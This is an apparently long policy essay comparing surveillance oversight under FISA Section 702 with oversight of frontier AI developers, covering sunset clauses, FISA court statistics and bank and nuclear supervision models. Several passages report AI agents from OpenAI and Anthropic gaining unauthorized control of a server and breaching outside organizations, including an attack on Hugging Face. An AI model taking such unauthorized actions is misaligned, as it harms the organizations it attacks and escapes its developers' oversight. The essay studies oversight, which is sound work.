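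The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is a sensible compromise, because Congress could create it now without deciding how to regulate every model. However, the commerce secretary could use it only after recognizing an imminent catastrophe, and OpenAI's staff failed to see what their agents' messages meant in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. A lower threshold for a short pause would help. For example, the secretary could stop a test for a few days once agents had gained unauthorized control of a server, as OpenAI's agents had by July 5.

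Such a power also needs routine checks to supply the evidence. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, recently tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok undercover at Senator Maggie Hassan's request. All four eventually produced information that could help plan a terrorist attack, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI objected that the testers had used an older version of ChatGPT. The office could address that objection by repeating the test soon after each major release, but undercover testers can reach only public models. Checking internal models before an accident would require inspectors with a legal right to enter the company.

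## Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, which gives them a reason to revisit the law even without a scandal. Congress has included a sunset clause in every version of Section 702 since 2008.

Members of Congress who want to restrict a permanent surveillance law need majorities in both chambers and usually the president's signature. A sunset clause shifts that burden to the agency, which needs those votes to keep its power when the law is about to expire. Members who might block renewal can then ask for something in return, such as a secret court opinion or a tighter rule on searches. They have this leverage only if they are willing to let the power lapse and the agency fears losing it.

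### Four earlier deadlines

| Deadline | What the public learned beforehand | Reform won | Power added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702, 2012 | The FISA court had once found some collection unconstitutional | None | None |
| Section 702, 2018 | The NSA had broken its ban on searching upstream data for Americans | Rules for queries, a record of each search term for an American, and a court order in some criminal cases | A procedure for restarting "about" collection |
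| Section 215, 2020 | The NSA had shut down its phone records program, and the Carter Page applications contained serious errors | None | None; the power lapsed |
| Section 702, 2024 | The FBI's improper searches were widespread | Recorded reasons, approvals and audits for FBI searches | More companies can be forced to help, and drug trafficking counts as foreign intelligence |

The leverage failed most clearly in 2012, when Congress renewed the law unchanged for five years. Judge Bates had ruled against part of upstream collection 14 months earlier, but his opinion was still secret. The Director of National Intelligence's office had admitted only that the court had once found some collection unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment. The Senate rejected an amendment that pressed for the release of such opinions.

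The 2018 renewal achieved more. Its requirement to record search terms gave Judge Boasberg a legal basis for ruling against the FBI later that year. Its court order requirement was a weaker reform. It applied only when the FBI wanted to read search results in criminal investigations unrelated to national security, and official reports for the next several years list no such orders. The law also required the government to notify Congress before restarting "about" collection, though critics saw the clause on such collection as an invitation to restart it.

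In 2024 the agencies arguably gained more than they gave up. The Brennan Center says most of the new FBI rules were already bureau policy, and Goitein says the law let the government compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies and organizations. A House amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed on a 212–212 tie, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026). But Congress also set the next deadline only two years away.

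The duty to review major FISA court opinions for release, which dates from 2015, explains better than the sunset does why the public could read the table's disclosures about improper searches before the 2018 and 2024 votes. An approaching deadline mainly encourages officials to publish facts that favor renewal. The March 2026 fact sheets, for example, left out the court's objections to search filters.

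Section 215 is the only one of the four cases in which the agency lost the power. It expired on March 15, 2020. Two months later the Senate passed a renewal with a larger role for amici, but the Justice Department opposed it, President Trump urged House Republicans to vote no, citing the surveillance of his 2016 campaign, and the bill did not become law. The FBI could still use the old authority for investigations that had already begun, but for new ones it had only an earlier law covering a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms. The expiry therefore restricted surveillance more than the Senate's bill would have, but reformers did not get the larger role for amici.

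### Two stopgaps and a lapse in 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Early on April 17, House leaders tried to pass a five-year renewal with limited reforms, then the 18-month renewal without reforms that Trump wanted. Republicans who wanted stronger privacy protections helped defeat both. PBS's *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies* reported that the House agreed to a ten-day extension shortly after 2 a.m.

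On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill offered real concessions by requiring FBI lawyers to approve searches about Americans, requiring staff to send ODNI a written justification for each search, and making intentional misuse punishable by up to five years in prison. It did not require a warrant. According to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), an NPR story, the bill was "dead on arrival" in the Senate because Republican hardliners had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency.

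The next day both chambers extended the law to June 12 instead. Senator Ron Wyden had planned to block that extension and seek a three-week one. Fox News' *Congress extends controversial spy law for 45 days* reported that he relented after the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed to send the intelligence director a letter requesting the March court opinion. A sunset clause lets a senator seek disclosure in exchange for extending a law, but Wyden dropped his objection in return for a request, and the administration did not publish the opinion.

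Negotiators were moving toward a three-year deal with moderate reforms when Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that Democrats refused to renew the law while Pulte was the choice because they feared he would use surveillance against the president's opponents. Their demand had some connection to surveillance, since the director helps run the program, but withdrawing Pulte would not have changed any rule about searches.

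On June 5 the Senate voted 52–47 against taking up a renewal. Seven Republicans joined the Democrats, and CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) quotes one of them, Mike Lee, demanding a warrant requirement. On June 11 the House rejected a short extension 218–198, with 19 Republicans against it and seven Democrats in favor (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Section 702 expired the next day.

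The two groups that blocked renewal wanted different things, so the agencies could not have won over both with one concession. Trump announced a permanent nominee, Jay Clayton, hours after the House vote. *Senate Democrats Aren't Happy About Trump's Spy Law Ultimatum* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats then thought they were on a "glide path" to renewal until Trump paused the nomination. Clayton later took the job, but Congress still had not renewed the law.

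### Why collection continued

Under the law's transition rules, existing approvals stay in force after the law expires. The approval from March lets collection continue until March 17, 2027, about nine months after Section 702 expired.

Some lawmakers doubted that this would work, but their concerns look overstated. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told Roll Call that the theory had never been tested in court. Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chairman, worried that phone and Internet companies would lose their protection from lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service points out that the transition rules preserve that protection, and that in 2008 the court enforced an order issued under an earlier surveillance law that had since expired. A company that refuses to comply also risks a fine of $250,000 a day, KIOS reported.

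In November, Clayton testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* An agency that can keep collecting has little reason to make concessions quickly.

But the continuing approval also helped reformers. Supporters of Section 702 had warned that the program would "go dark" on June 12, and the Brennan Center accused them of using that fear to push through a bill without meaningful reforms. Once members knew that collection would not stop, they could more easily vote against the bill. The court's approval postponed the pressure on both sides until the approval is close to expiring.

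By then the agencies will have much more to lose. Without Section 702, the government would generally need a court order for each of its hundreds of thousands of targets. But it may still look for a way around Congress. In June the Republican chairmen of two Senate committees urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorizing surveillance to fill the gap.

### Attaching renewal to the defense bill

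After the November elections, Himes urged Congress to renew Section 702 before Democrats took control of both chambers in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that he expected "a very different 702" if the new Congress wrote the law. Republican Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense policy bill, which Congress almost always passes.

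Supporters argued that time was short. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought renewal could pass that year only as part of a larger bill. Waiting might also leave officials too little time to get new court orders before March 17. Goitein replied that applying for new approvals would automatically extend the old ones until the court ruled. That would resolve the concern about delay in court, but presumably only if Congress had restored the law by then.

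More than two dozen groups, including the ACLU and the EFF, asked congressional leaders on November 12 to keep Section 702 out of the defense bill (Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*). They had the better argument about leverage, because once negotiators put a renewal in the final text, a member who wants a warrant requirement can usually only accept the renewal or vote against the entire defense bill. Congress had already used a defense bill for a short extension in 2023. A separate bill doesn't guarantee a vote on warrants either, since House leaders had blocked warrant amendments in April.

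The outcome was still open in early December. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on December 4, listed the final text of the defense bill as the next thing to watch. Party leaders were reportedly considering combining that bill with one to fund the government, which would make it even harder to vote against (Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*). Negotiators were also discussing funding the government only until late March (The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026)). If they agree to that, the next Congress could face another must-pass bill in the same month that the court's approval expires.

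### Who gains when an AI law expires

An agency has a reason to bargain when its surveillance power is due to expire, because it would lose authority. Companies gain freedom when a duty on them expires, so a developer that dislikes filing incident reports could wait for the reporting law to end, or offer to support renewal in exchange for weaker rules.

Utah's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which requires some businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI, was due to expire in 2025. Legislators extended it to July 2027 but narrowed the disclosure requirement in the same session. The expiry date may not have caused the change, since Utah could have narrowed the law anyway, but companies had no reason to fear a deadline that would have ended the requirement.

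A government power to review AI models should be treated like a surveillance power. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the Energy Department demand code and models, and the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend dangerous models. If either power had an expiry date, Congress could refuse to renew it until officials disclosed how many models they had examined, what they had found and whether they had treated companies equally. Congress has no such opportunity with the classified testing under Executive Order 14409, because the order can continue without its vote.

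Unlike most people secretly surveilled under Section 702, frontier developers know which powers apply to them and can hire lobbyists to push for those powers to expire. A sunset on model review could make the agency more open, but it could also let the companies get rid of a useful check.

An expiring exemption rightly puts pressure on the company, which loses the exemption unless it is renewed. Under Senator Ted Cruz's proposed SANDBOX Act, a company could ask the government to waive or modify federal rules that stood in the way of an AI product. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed a limited number of times. To renew it, the company would have to come back and explain what had happened. Critics may still reasonably object to granting the waivers at all.

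Other AI laws rely on reviews. From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The law's duties continue even if legislators ignore the advice. The EU AI Act also schedules periodic reviews of its rules, but the rules don't expire.

The Act grants some of the European Commission's powers for only five years from August 2024, including its power to adjust the computing threshold for the most heavily regulated models. The Commission must report on these powers nine months before they expire. They then renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. Automatic renewal prevents an accidental lapse, but it gives the Commission much less reason to bargain than it would have if renewal required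 a vote.

### Better deadlines

Congress could make part of a power depend on the release of a specific report. It would probably waive a penalty as drastic as ending all of Section 702 because officials missed the September deadline for the court opinion. A more credible rule would suspend the FBI's searches for Americans until officials released the opinion, with an exception for emergencies. Foreign collection would continue, and the officials withholding the opinion would have a reason to publish it.

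If an AI testing agency misses a report, the law could suspend its power to open routine reviews of new models, but not its power to act on an imminent danger. The same penalty would make no sense for a developer. A developer that misses a report should keep its duties and lose something it wants, such as a waiver or permission to keep using a risky internal model.

Legislators could also require an independent review before renewal. Britain did this in 2014, when Parliament passed an emergency surveillance law that expired at the end of 2016 and required a review by David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. His 2015 report recommended that judges approve interception warrants. The replacement law required a judge's approval as well as a minister's, though it also gave the agencies' bulk collection powers a firmer legal basis.

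The reviewer must still be able to report when the law is due for renewal, and PCLOB had lost its quorum well before the 2026 deadline. If Congress had made renewal depend on a report from a full board, the president would have had a reason to fill the empty seats. Duties on companies should instead remain in force if the review is late, because otherwise a developer could gain by delaying it.

Finally, the law should say what happens to existing orders when the power expires. For routine surveillance or testing, a wind-down of perhaps 60 days would avoid a sudden stop without removing the pressure for most of a year. An order suspending a dangerous model should last longer. If the commerce secretary suspended a model in November and the power expired on December 31, the developer should still have to show that it had fixed the problem before restarting the model.

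## How far the comparison holds

Most of the reforms discussed so far, from amici to sunset clauses, are based on the premise that surveillance oversight often failed. Defenders of that oversight think it worked better than a list of scandals suggests. AI developers also differ from intelligence agencies in ways that could make them easier or harder to oversee, and banks or nuclear plants may be a better comparison.

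### Goldsmith's defense of the system

The broadest defense comes from Jack Goldsmith, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under President Bush. In *Power and Constraint* (Goldsmith 2012), he accepts that presidents gained enormous power after the September 11 attacks, but argues that thousands of barely visible constraints also made the presidency "unprecedentedly accountable". He credits courts, committees, government lawyers, journalists and activist groups.

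One of Goldsmith's main examples is the CIA's detention and interrogation program. The agency's inspector general, John Helgerson, investigated it, and other investigations followed. Goldsmith wrote that no CIA program, including those the Church Committee examined, had received so much scrutiny. The Federation of American Scientists' 2012 review of his book, *Power and Constraint*, gives his argument extra weight because he does not share the aims of many of the activists he praises.

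Katyal (2013), in *Stochastic Constraint*, agrees that these pressures restrained the presidency but objects that most of them came after the president had acted and that many depended on leaks. A president who acts first can claim as much power as he dares, and Congress and the courts then have to persuade him to give some of it up. Katyal contrasts this with Abraham Lincoln, who suspended the right to challenge detention in 1861 but called Congress into special session and promised to accept its decision. When a program is secret, Congress has no such chance to decide. Azmy, in *An insufficiently accountable presidency*, doubts that the groups Goldsmith praises were as capable as he thinks.

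The phone records program supports both Goldsmith's theory and Katyal's objection to it. A leak, a lawsuit and a new statute ended the program, much as Goldsmith would predict, but only nine years after the FISA court first approved it. AI companies already face a similar mix of outside critics. The Midas Project, for example, challenged OpenAI within days of the GPT-5.3-Codex release. Katyal's objection matters more for AI, because outside pressure could come too late to prevent an irreversible accident.

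Some of the constraints Goldsmith described have weakened since 2012. In Executive Functions' *Trump's Impact on Executive Power, Eleven Months In*, he and Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, found that President Trump had gained "unprecedented vertical control over the executive branch" in his first eleven months back in office, partly through loyalty tests and quick firings. They called the overall record mixed, because courts had blocked many of his other actions. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* judged the common view that he had brought the inspectors general under his control "largely, but not entirely, correct". A president can evidently weaken overseers inside the executive branch much more easily than he can weaken courts.

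### How often the FISA court demands changes

Critics have long called the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a rubber stamp. In 2013 the court confirmed that it approved 99 percent of wiretap applications (KBIA, 2013). But it also told senators in a letter that 24.4 percent of the matters it received from July through September of that year had involved substantive changes.

Both figures can be right because the government must send the court a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. If the judge or the court's staff raise a problem, the government can revise the draft or drop it, so a final application has usually passed the hardest questions already. The Department of Justice (2026) reported two sets of figures for 2025:

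- Of 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, the court modified eight, or about 3 percent.
- Of 257 proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches, it modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. Together these make up 39 percent.

The comparable share for proposed applications in 2024 was about 26 percent, based on figures from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Judges may have become stricter in 2025, or the government may have sent them worse drafts.

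Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, told CIO in 2013 that such data were "practically useless" without knowing what the court had changed. The count doesn't distinguish modifications that change whom the government may watch from those that just add a reporting requirement. It also misses some of the court's influence, because it excludes cases in which a judge's questions led the government to supply more facts without changing the proposed order.

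These figures show that the court does not approve everything it receives, but they do not show that it could catch a false or incomplete application. Four judges approved the surveillance of Carter Page because the FBI had left out facts that would have prompted questions.

### How many violations were deliberate

Defenders also argue that most violations were mistakes. In 2023 the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, found no evidence that the FBI had willfully misused Section 702 for political purposes. According to Fox News, the board noted that the Justice Department had identified only three cases of intentional misconduct among millions of FBI searches.

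PCLOB's findings are more mixed. In 2014 the board unanimously concluded that Section 702 would be a "relatively poor vehicle" for suppressing dissent, because the law bars the government from targeting Americans and from comprehensively monitoring any of them. In 2023 it reported "several examples" of people deliberately trying to get around the rules, and tens of thousands of improper searches related to civil unrest. The Brennan Center's *PCLOB Report on FISA Section 702* (2023), a collection of quotations chosen by a critic of the program, also includes the board's view that examining Americans' messages intrudes on their privacy even without an improper purpose.

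PCLOB's 2026 staff report is more favorable. From 2021 through 2024, at least 99.82 percent of the NSA's targeting decisions and 99.96 percent of the FBI's followed the rules. The staff also worried that audits and fear of discipline were discouraging FBI analysts from making useful searches. Nextgov noted that this was an unusual emphasis for a watchdog that had historically focused on misuse. Still, the defenders are right to count the loss of useful searches as a real drawback of oversight.

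The evidence supports the defenders' claim that mistakes were far more common than deliberate abuse, but mistakes can add up. *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023), by the privacy advocacy group CDT, estimated that the FBI still ran more than 8,000 improper searches in 2022, over 20 a day, after its first reforms. The figure of three intentional cases is also a minimum, because an analyst who wants to look up an ex-partner can write down a plausible reason, and an auditor who reads only that reason may never suspect anything.

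### Why known failures cannot give a failure rate

In April 2023 the FISA court put the FBI's compliance rate at over 98 percent. The court also warned, according to The Record, that serious violations might have "gone undetected" because the Justice Department could examine only a "fraction" of the searches. Since 2024 the department has had to audit every logged FBI search about an American. This largely fixes the problem, except for searches that leave no log.

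The wider record of surveillance failures has the same weakness. The public knows about a failure only if someone detected it and someone disclosed it. If investigators know of 20 serious violations, they can't tell from that number alone whether there were about 25, of which they detected 80 percent, or about 400, of which they detected 5 percent.

A list of scandals can also make oversight look worse than it is, because it leaves out what oversight deterred. Nobody can directly count the searches that analysts decided against because a lawyer would read the justification, or the programs that officials never proposed because they expected a judge to refuse.

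Investigators can estimate a failure rate if they choose what to examine without knowing in advance where the problems are. In the inspector general's review of about 7,000 surveillance applications, for example, about 2.6 percent had missing or incomplete supporting files. That figure is much better evidence of how often the FBI broke its own rule than the Page scandal is, though a missing file doesn't prove that an application was wrong.

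Two independent auditors can also estimate how many violations they have both missed. Suppose one finds 20 violations, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second auditor has found half of the violations on the first auditor's list, so it has probably found about half of all violations. That suggests a total of 30, including five that neither auditor found. The calculation fails if some violations are hidden from both auditors. For example, two audits of the FBI's search logs would both have missed the participants filter.

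AI incident counts have an even larger selection problem. METR had documented 44 incidents by the time it proposed independent investigations, but nobody knows how many times agents ran without incident or how many incidents went unnoticed. OpenAI has disclosed many breaches partly because it is searching its old logs, so a rival with fewer known breaches may have safer agents or may have searched less thoroughly.

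### Private companies and trade secrets

Enforcement is easier against an AI developer because it is a private company. A regulator can fine it or take it to an ordinary court. The company cannot classify the evidence, dismiss the inspector general or charge an employee with espionage.

An intelligence agency needs legal authority for what it does, while a company may train any model that the law does not prohibit. A judge can ask the NSA which statute allows a program, but a regulator who objects to a developer's internal model has to find a statute that forbids it, and may not find one. Enforcement also becomes less reliable when the government is a customer or wants early access to the model for its own purposes.

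Trade secrecy hinders oversight less than classification does. Regulators in many industries receive trade secrets, and they can share them with hired experts under a confidentiality agreement instead of waiting for security clearances. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) proposes treating the riskiest models and the methods for building them as state secrets, with cleared staff and secure data centers that the government audits. This would give up much of the advantage of trade secrecy.

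Arnold has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, so he doesn't make this proposal lightly. He cites a report on the AI industry that describes how attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyze a data center. The threat of theft is a strong reason to protect a model's weights and training methods, but a much weaker reason to classify whether the company ran its safety tests or how many incidents it had. If the government classified everything about a high-risk model, legislators could be unable to consult experts, as Senator Rockefeller was.

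### Public products, competitors and investors

Outsiders can test released models but not internal ones, so only the released models are easier to oversee than surveillance programs. Kwon and Casper add that a company's internal choices shape its later products, so problems can begin long before outsiders have anything to test.

Competition among AI companies helps overseers find problems in public models, but makes it harder to get companies to slow down. A rival has the skill and the motive to expose a flaw in a released model, and a company that suffers a breach may disclose it, as Hugging Face did. The NSA, by contrast, has no domestic competitor that could test its programs. But competition was also Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause, and it can lead OpenAI to adjust its safeguards.

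Investors could also demand information that regulators lack. They may sue if a company misleads them about a serious risk, and they could lose a lot of money in a major accident. But they also lose money when a release is delayed, and they bear only part of the harm from a disaster that mostly affects other people. Investors can add useful pressure, but they have little reason to protect the public from dangers that might not hurt the share price.

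### Lobbying, relocation and staff

Intelligence agencies lobby too. Before Section 702 lapsed, its supporters wrongly warned that collection would stop at once. But AI developers have more ways to influence the law, because they can fund political campaigns, hire lobbyists and circulate their own draft bills, as Anthropic did. This makes AI oversight harder, especially when a law needs renewing.

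A developer can also threaten to move, which the NSA cannot do. The threat is less serious for public models because a government can regulate companies based elsewhere if they sell in its market, as the EU does with its rules for general-purpose models. But a company could move a model's training and internal use to another jurisdiction and never sell the model in the first one. Relocation is therefore most useful for avoiding oversight of internal models, which outsiders already know least about.

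Staff mobility in AI probably helps overseers learn about problems, because experienced people take their general knowledge with them when they move between companies and research groups. It also makes regulatory capture more likely. An official who hopes for a job at a developer may avoid antagonizing it, and a regulator may struggle to keep staff who could earn far more in industry. Former intelligence officials also take jobs with contractors, so mobility in the two fields differs only in degree.

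### Fast and unpredictable systems

The speed of AI development makes oversight harder. FISA's 1978 definitions lasted almost three decades before officials called them outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a definition that became outdated much faster. SB 1047, a California bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, which performed better when it used more computing power to answer a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding but almost certainly would have fallen below the bill's threshold.

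Unpredictable behavior makes oversight even harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A law that applied only after a developer had found such an ability would give developers a reason not to look for it. Surveillance law never had quite this problem, because the NSA's engineers could find out what their systems did by examining them.

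A model's actions are easier to investigate than an analyst's in one respect. An investigator can't rerun an analyst's decision from 2008 with one fact changed, but an investigator with the right access can give the same version of a model the same task a thousand times, changing one instruction at a time. Repeating the task this way could show what triggers a harmful action, even if nobody understands the model's internal workings. These tests are less useful when the model can tell them from real work, or when the environment it originally acted in no longer exists.

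### Time to disclosure

The known AI breaches became public much faster than the best-known surveillance problems:

| Episode | Began | Public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Bush's warrantless surveillance | Late 2001 | December 2005 | About 4 years |
| Bulk phone records under court orders | May 2006 | June 2013 | 7 years |
| Errors in the Carter Page applications | October 2016 | December 2019 | 3 years and 2 months |
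| FBI searches about protesters | Mid-2020 | May 2023 | Nearly 3 years |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | July 16 (the attack); July 21 (OpenAI's role) | 5 to 10 days |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | September 23, 2026 | 97 days |
| Anthropic's breaches of three organizations | From April 2026 | July 30, 2026 | Up to 4 months |

Part of this difference is probably real. The AI breaches affected other organizations, some of which could detect them, and no law made it a crime for the victims to speak. OpenAI could also notify Services Australia without asking a government to declassify anything.

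But the comparison is not quite fair, because the surveillance delays mostly involve long-running practices inside an agency, while the AI delays involve attacks on outsiders. OpenAI's narrow reading of its own safeguards rule might be a closer match. That reading was disclosed about ten months after the rule was published, though OpenAI may not have settled on the reading until late in that period.

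A more serious problem is that long delays have had little time to appear. OpenAI's search of its old logs goes back only to November 2025, so as of early December 2026 it could not reveal a delay much longer than 13 months. Each of the four surveillance episodes in the table was still unknown to the public 13 months after it began, so a comparison of disclosure times made at that point would have included none of them.

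A short observation period can make breaches seem to come to light sooner than they do. Suppose agents cause ten breaches in one month. Five become public after three months, and five stay hidden for five years. A year after the breaches, an observer knows of only five, with an average delay of three months. The average for all ten is 31.5 months.

Undiscovered incidents could therefore overturn AI oversight's apparent advantage in speed of disclosure, especially if they happened inside a developer and harmed no outsider who might complain. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organizations, while the table gives dates for only three sets of breaches. If OpenAI's search finds a serious breach from late 2025, the gap between AI and surveillance will shrink. If independent investigators search several companies' older logs and find nothing important, the evidence that AI incidents are disclosed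 faster will be much stronger.

### Bank supervision

Some researchers think regulators should look to other industries instead. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes an approach based on bank supervision. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at all levels and evaluate a new product before it reaches the market. They can also require changes when they see a worrying pattern. Wills would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation, unless the developer agreed to similar supervision.

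This model shows more clearly than the intelligence comparison how an overseer can act before anyone has proved a violation. The FISA court mostly approves applications and reacts to reports. A supervisor who learned on July 5 that OpenAI's agents had taken control of a server could have demanded tighter controls before testing resumed, without deciding whether the event met California's definition of a critical safety incident. The model also gives developers a reason to be honest, because they can expect lighter treatment if they cooperate.

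Wills acknowledges that supervisors may become too deferential, especially when the industry pays much better. They could also use their discretion arbitrarily, and the secrets they collect would attract hackers. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore limits supervision to cases where no other kind of regulation would work.

Federal Reserve supervisors had identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023, but they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. Like the FISA court with the FBI's searches, they had information about the problem and powers they could have used sooner, so better access alone would not have been enough.

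### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to focus on large developers instead of particular models. Their illustrative version would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company's spending changes more slowly than its technology, so legislators would not have to keep redefining what counts as a dangerous model.

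A bank's mistake can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a pill that has left the factory usually doesn't become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. AI resembles banking in this respect because developers keep changing their models and the systems around them. Some risks, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or a company's secret decision to abolish an internal safety check, don't come from any one model.

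This approach explains the Hugging Face attack well, because testing one model would not have revealed that nobody at OpenAI had put the warning signs together. It also fits the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about how OpenAI interpreted its own rules. But it does not really contradict the surveillance record, since the NSA's alert list also failed partly because lawyers and engineers within the agency did not understand one another.

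A spending threshold could miss a smaller company that cheaply copies a powerful model. It also determines only which companies the law covers. A regulator would still need inspectors, access to records and the power to order changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave those requirements open.

### Nuclear plants and other confidential inspections

Regulators can protect an operator's confidential information without relying on the operator's reports, as they do in nuclear power. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. An inspector can check whether a plant's security arrangements exist while the plant keeps them secret. Kwon and Casper also cite drug companies, which must give regulators detailed trial plans and results before and during testing.

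Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American security regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. They concluded that such a regime needs a capable institution, security requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. When any of these is weak, companies comply less. Their strictest proposal for AI includes in-person inspections, attacks by government testers to look for weaknesses, and the power to suspend a developer's operations. They expect it to provide the most security but impose the highest costs.

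The framework explains some surveillance failures more clearly than secrecy does. Enforcement was the weak element in the case of the FBI's improper searches, and better enforcement might have helped even if everything else had stayed secret.

Nuclear inspection is a less helpful guide to judging an AI model's behavior. Inspectors can measure radiation and account for fuel, but copying a model leaves the original in place, and nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether a model will deceive its developer. The comparison works best for questions that physical evidence or documents can answer, such as who can access the weights, which computers are running and whether engineers carried out a promised test.

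Intelligence oversight remains a closer comparison than bank supervision or nuclear inspection when an overseer knows something important but cannot tell the public, or when the government itself is using or testing the model. Those other fields offer less guidance on problems such as a secret interpretation of surveillance law or a president who dismisses the people checking his agencies.

### The ten cases and the four causes

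The table below grades the evidence that each suspected cause of failure has already affected AI oversight. "Strong" means a documented episode shows the cause limiting what an overseer or outsider could learn or do. "Weak" means the evidence is disputed or indirect, or shows only a risk. "Absent" means there is no public AI example, though undiscovered ones may exist.

None of the entries for capture is strong, because nobody has shown that an evaluator softened a finding. The entry for information asymmetry in government testing is strong, but it concerns information that officials have kept from Congress and the public, not information that developers have kept from officials.

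| Case | Information asymmetry | Self-reporting | Capture | Technical opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers who misunderstand a system | Weak | Weak | Absent | Strong: METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol robustly |
| Secret readings and rewritten commitments | Weak | Strong: OpenAI judged its own compliance | Absent | Strong: OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy |
| Self-reported violations | Strong: OpenAI limited the period METR could examine | Strong: Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI | Weak | Weak |
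| Published statistics | Weak | Weak | Absent | Absent |
| Classified testing of unreleased models | Strong: the government withheld the testing framework | Absent | Weak | Weak |
| Outside challengers | Strong: Transluce's access falls short of an employee's | Weak | Weak | Absent |
| Whistleblower channels | Weak | Weak | Absent | Weak |
| Classified government AI programs | Strong: Anthropic could not see how the Defense Department used Claude | Absent | Absent | Weak |
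| Reform after scandal | Weak | Weak | Weak | Absent |
| Laws that expire | Absent | Absent | Weak | Absent |
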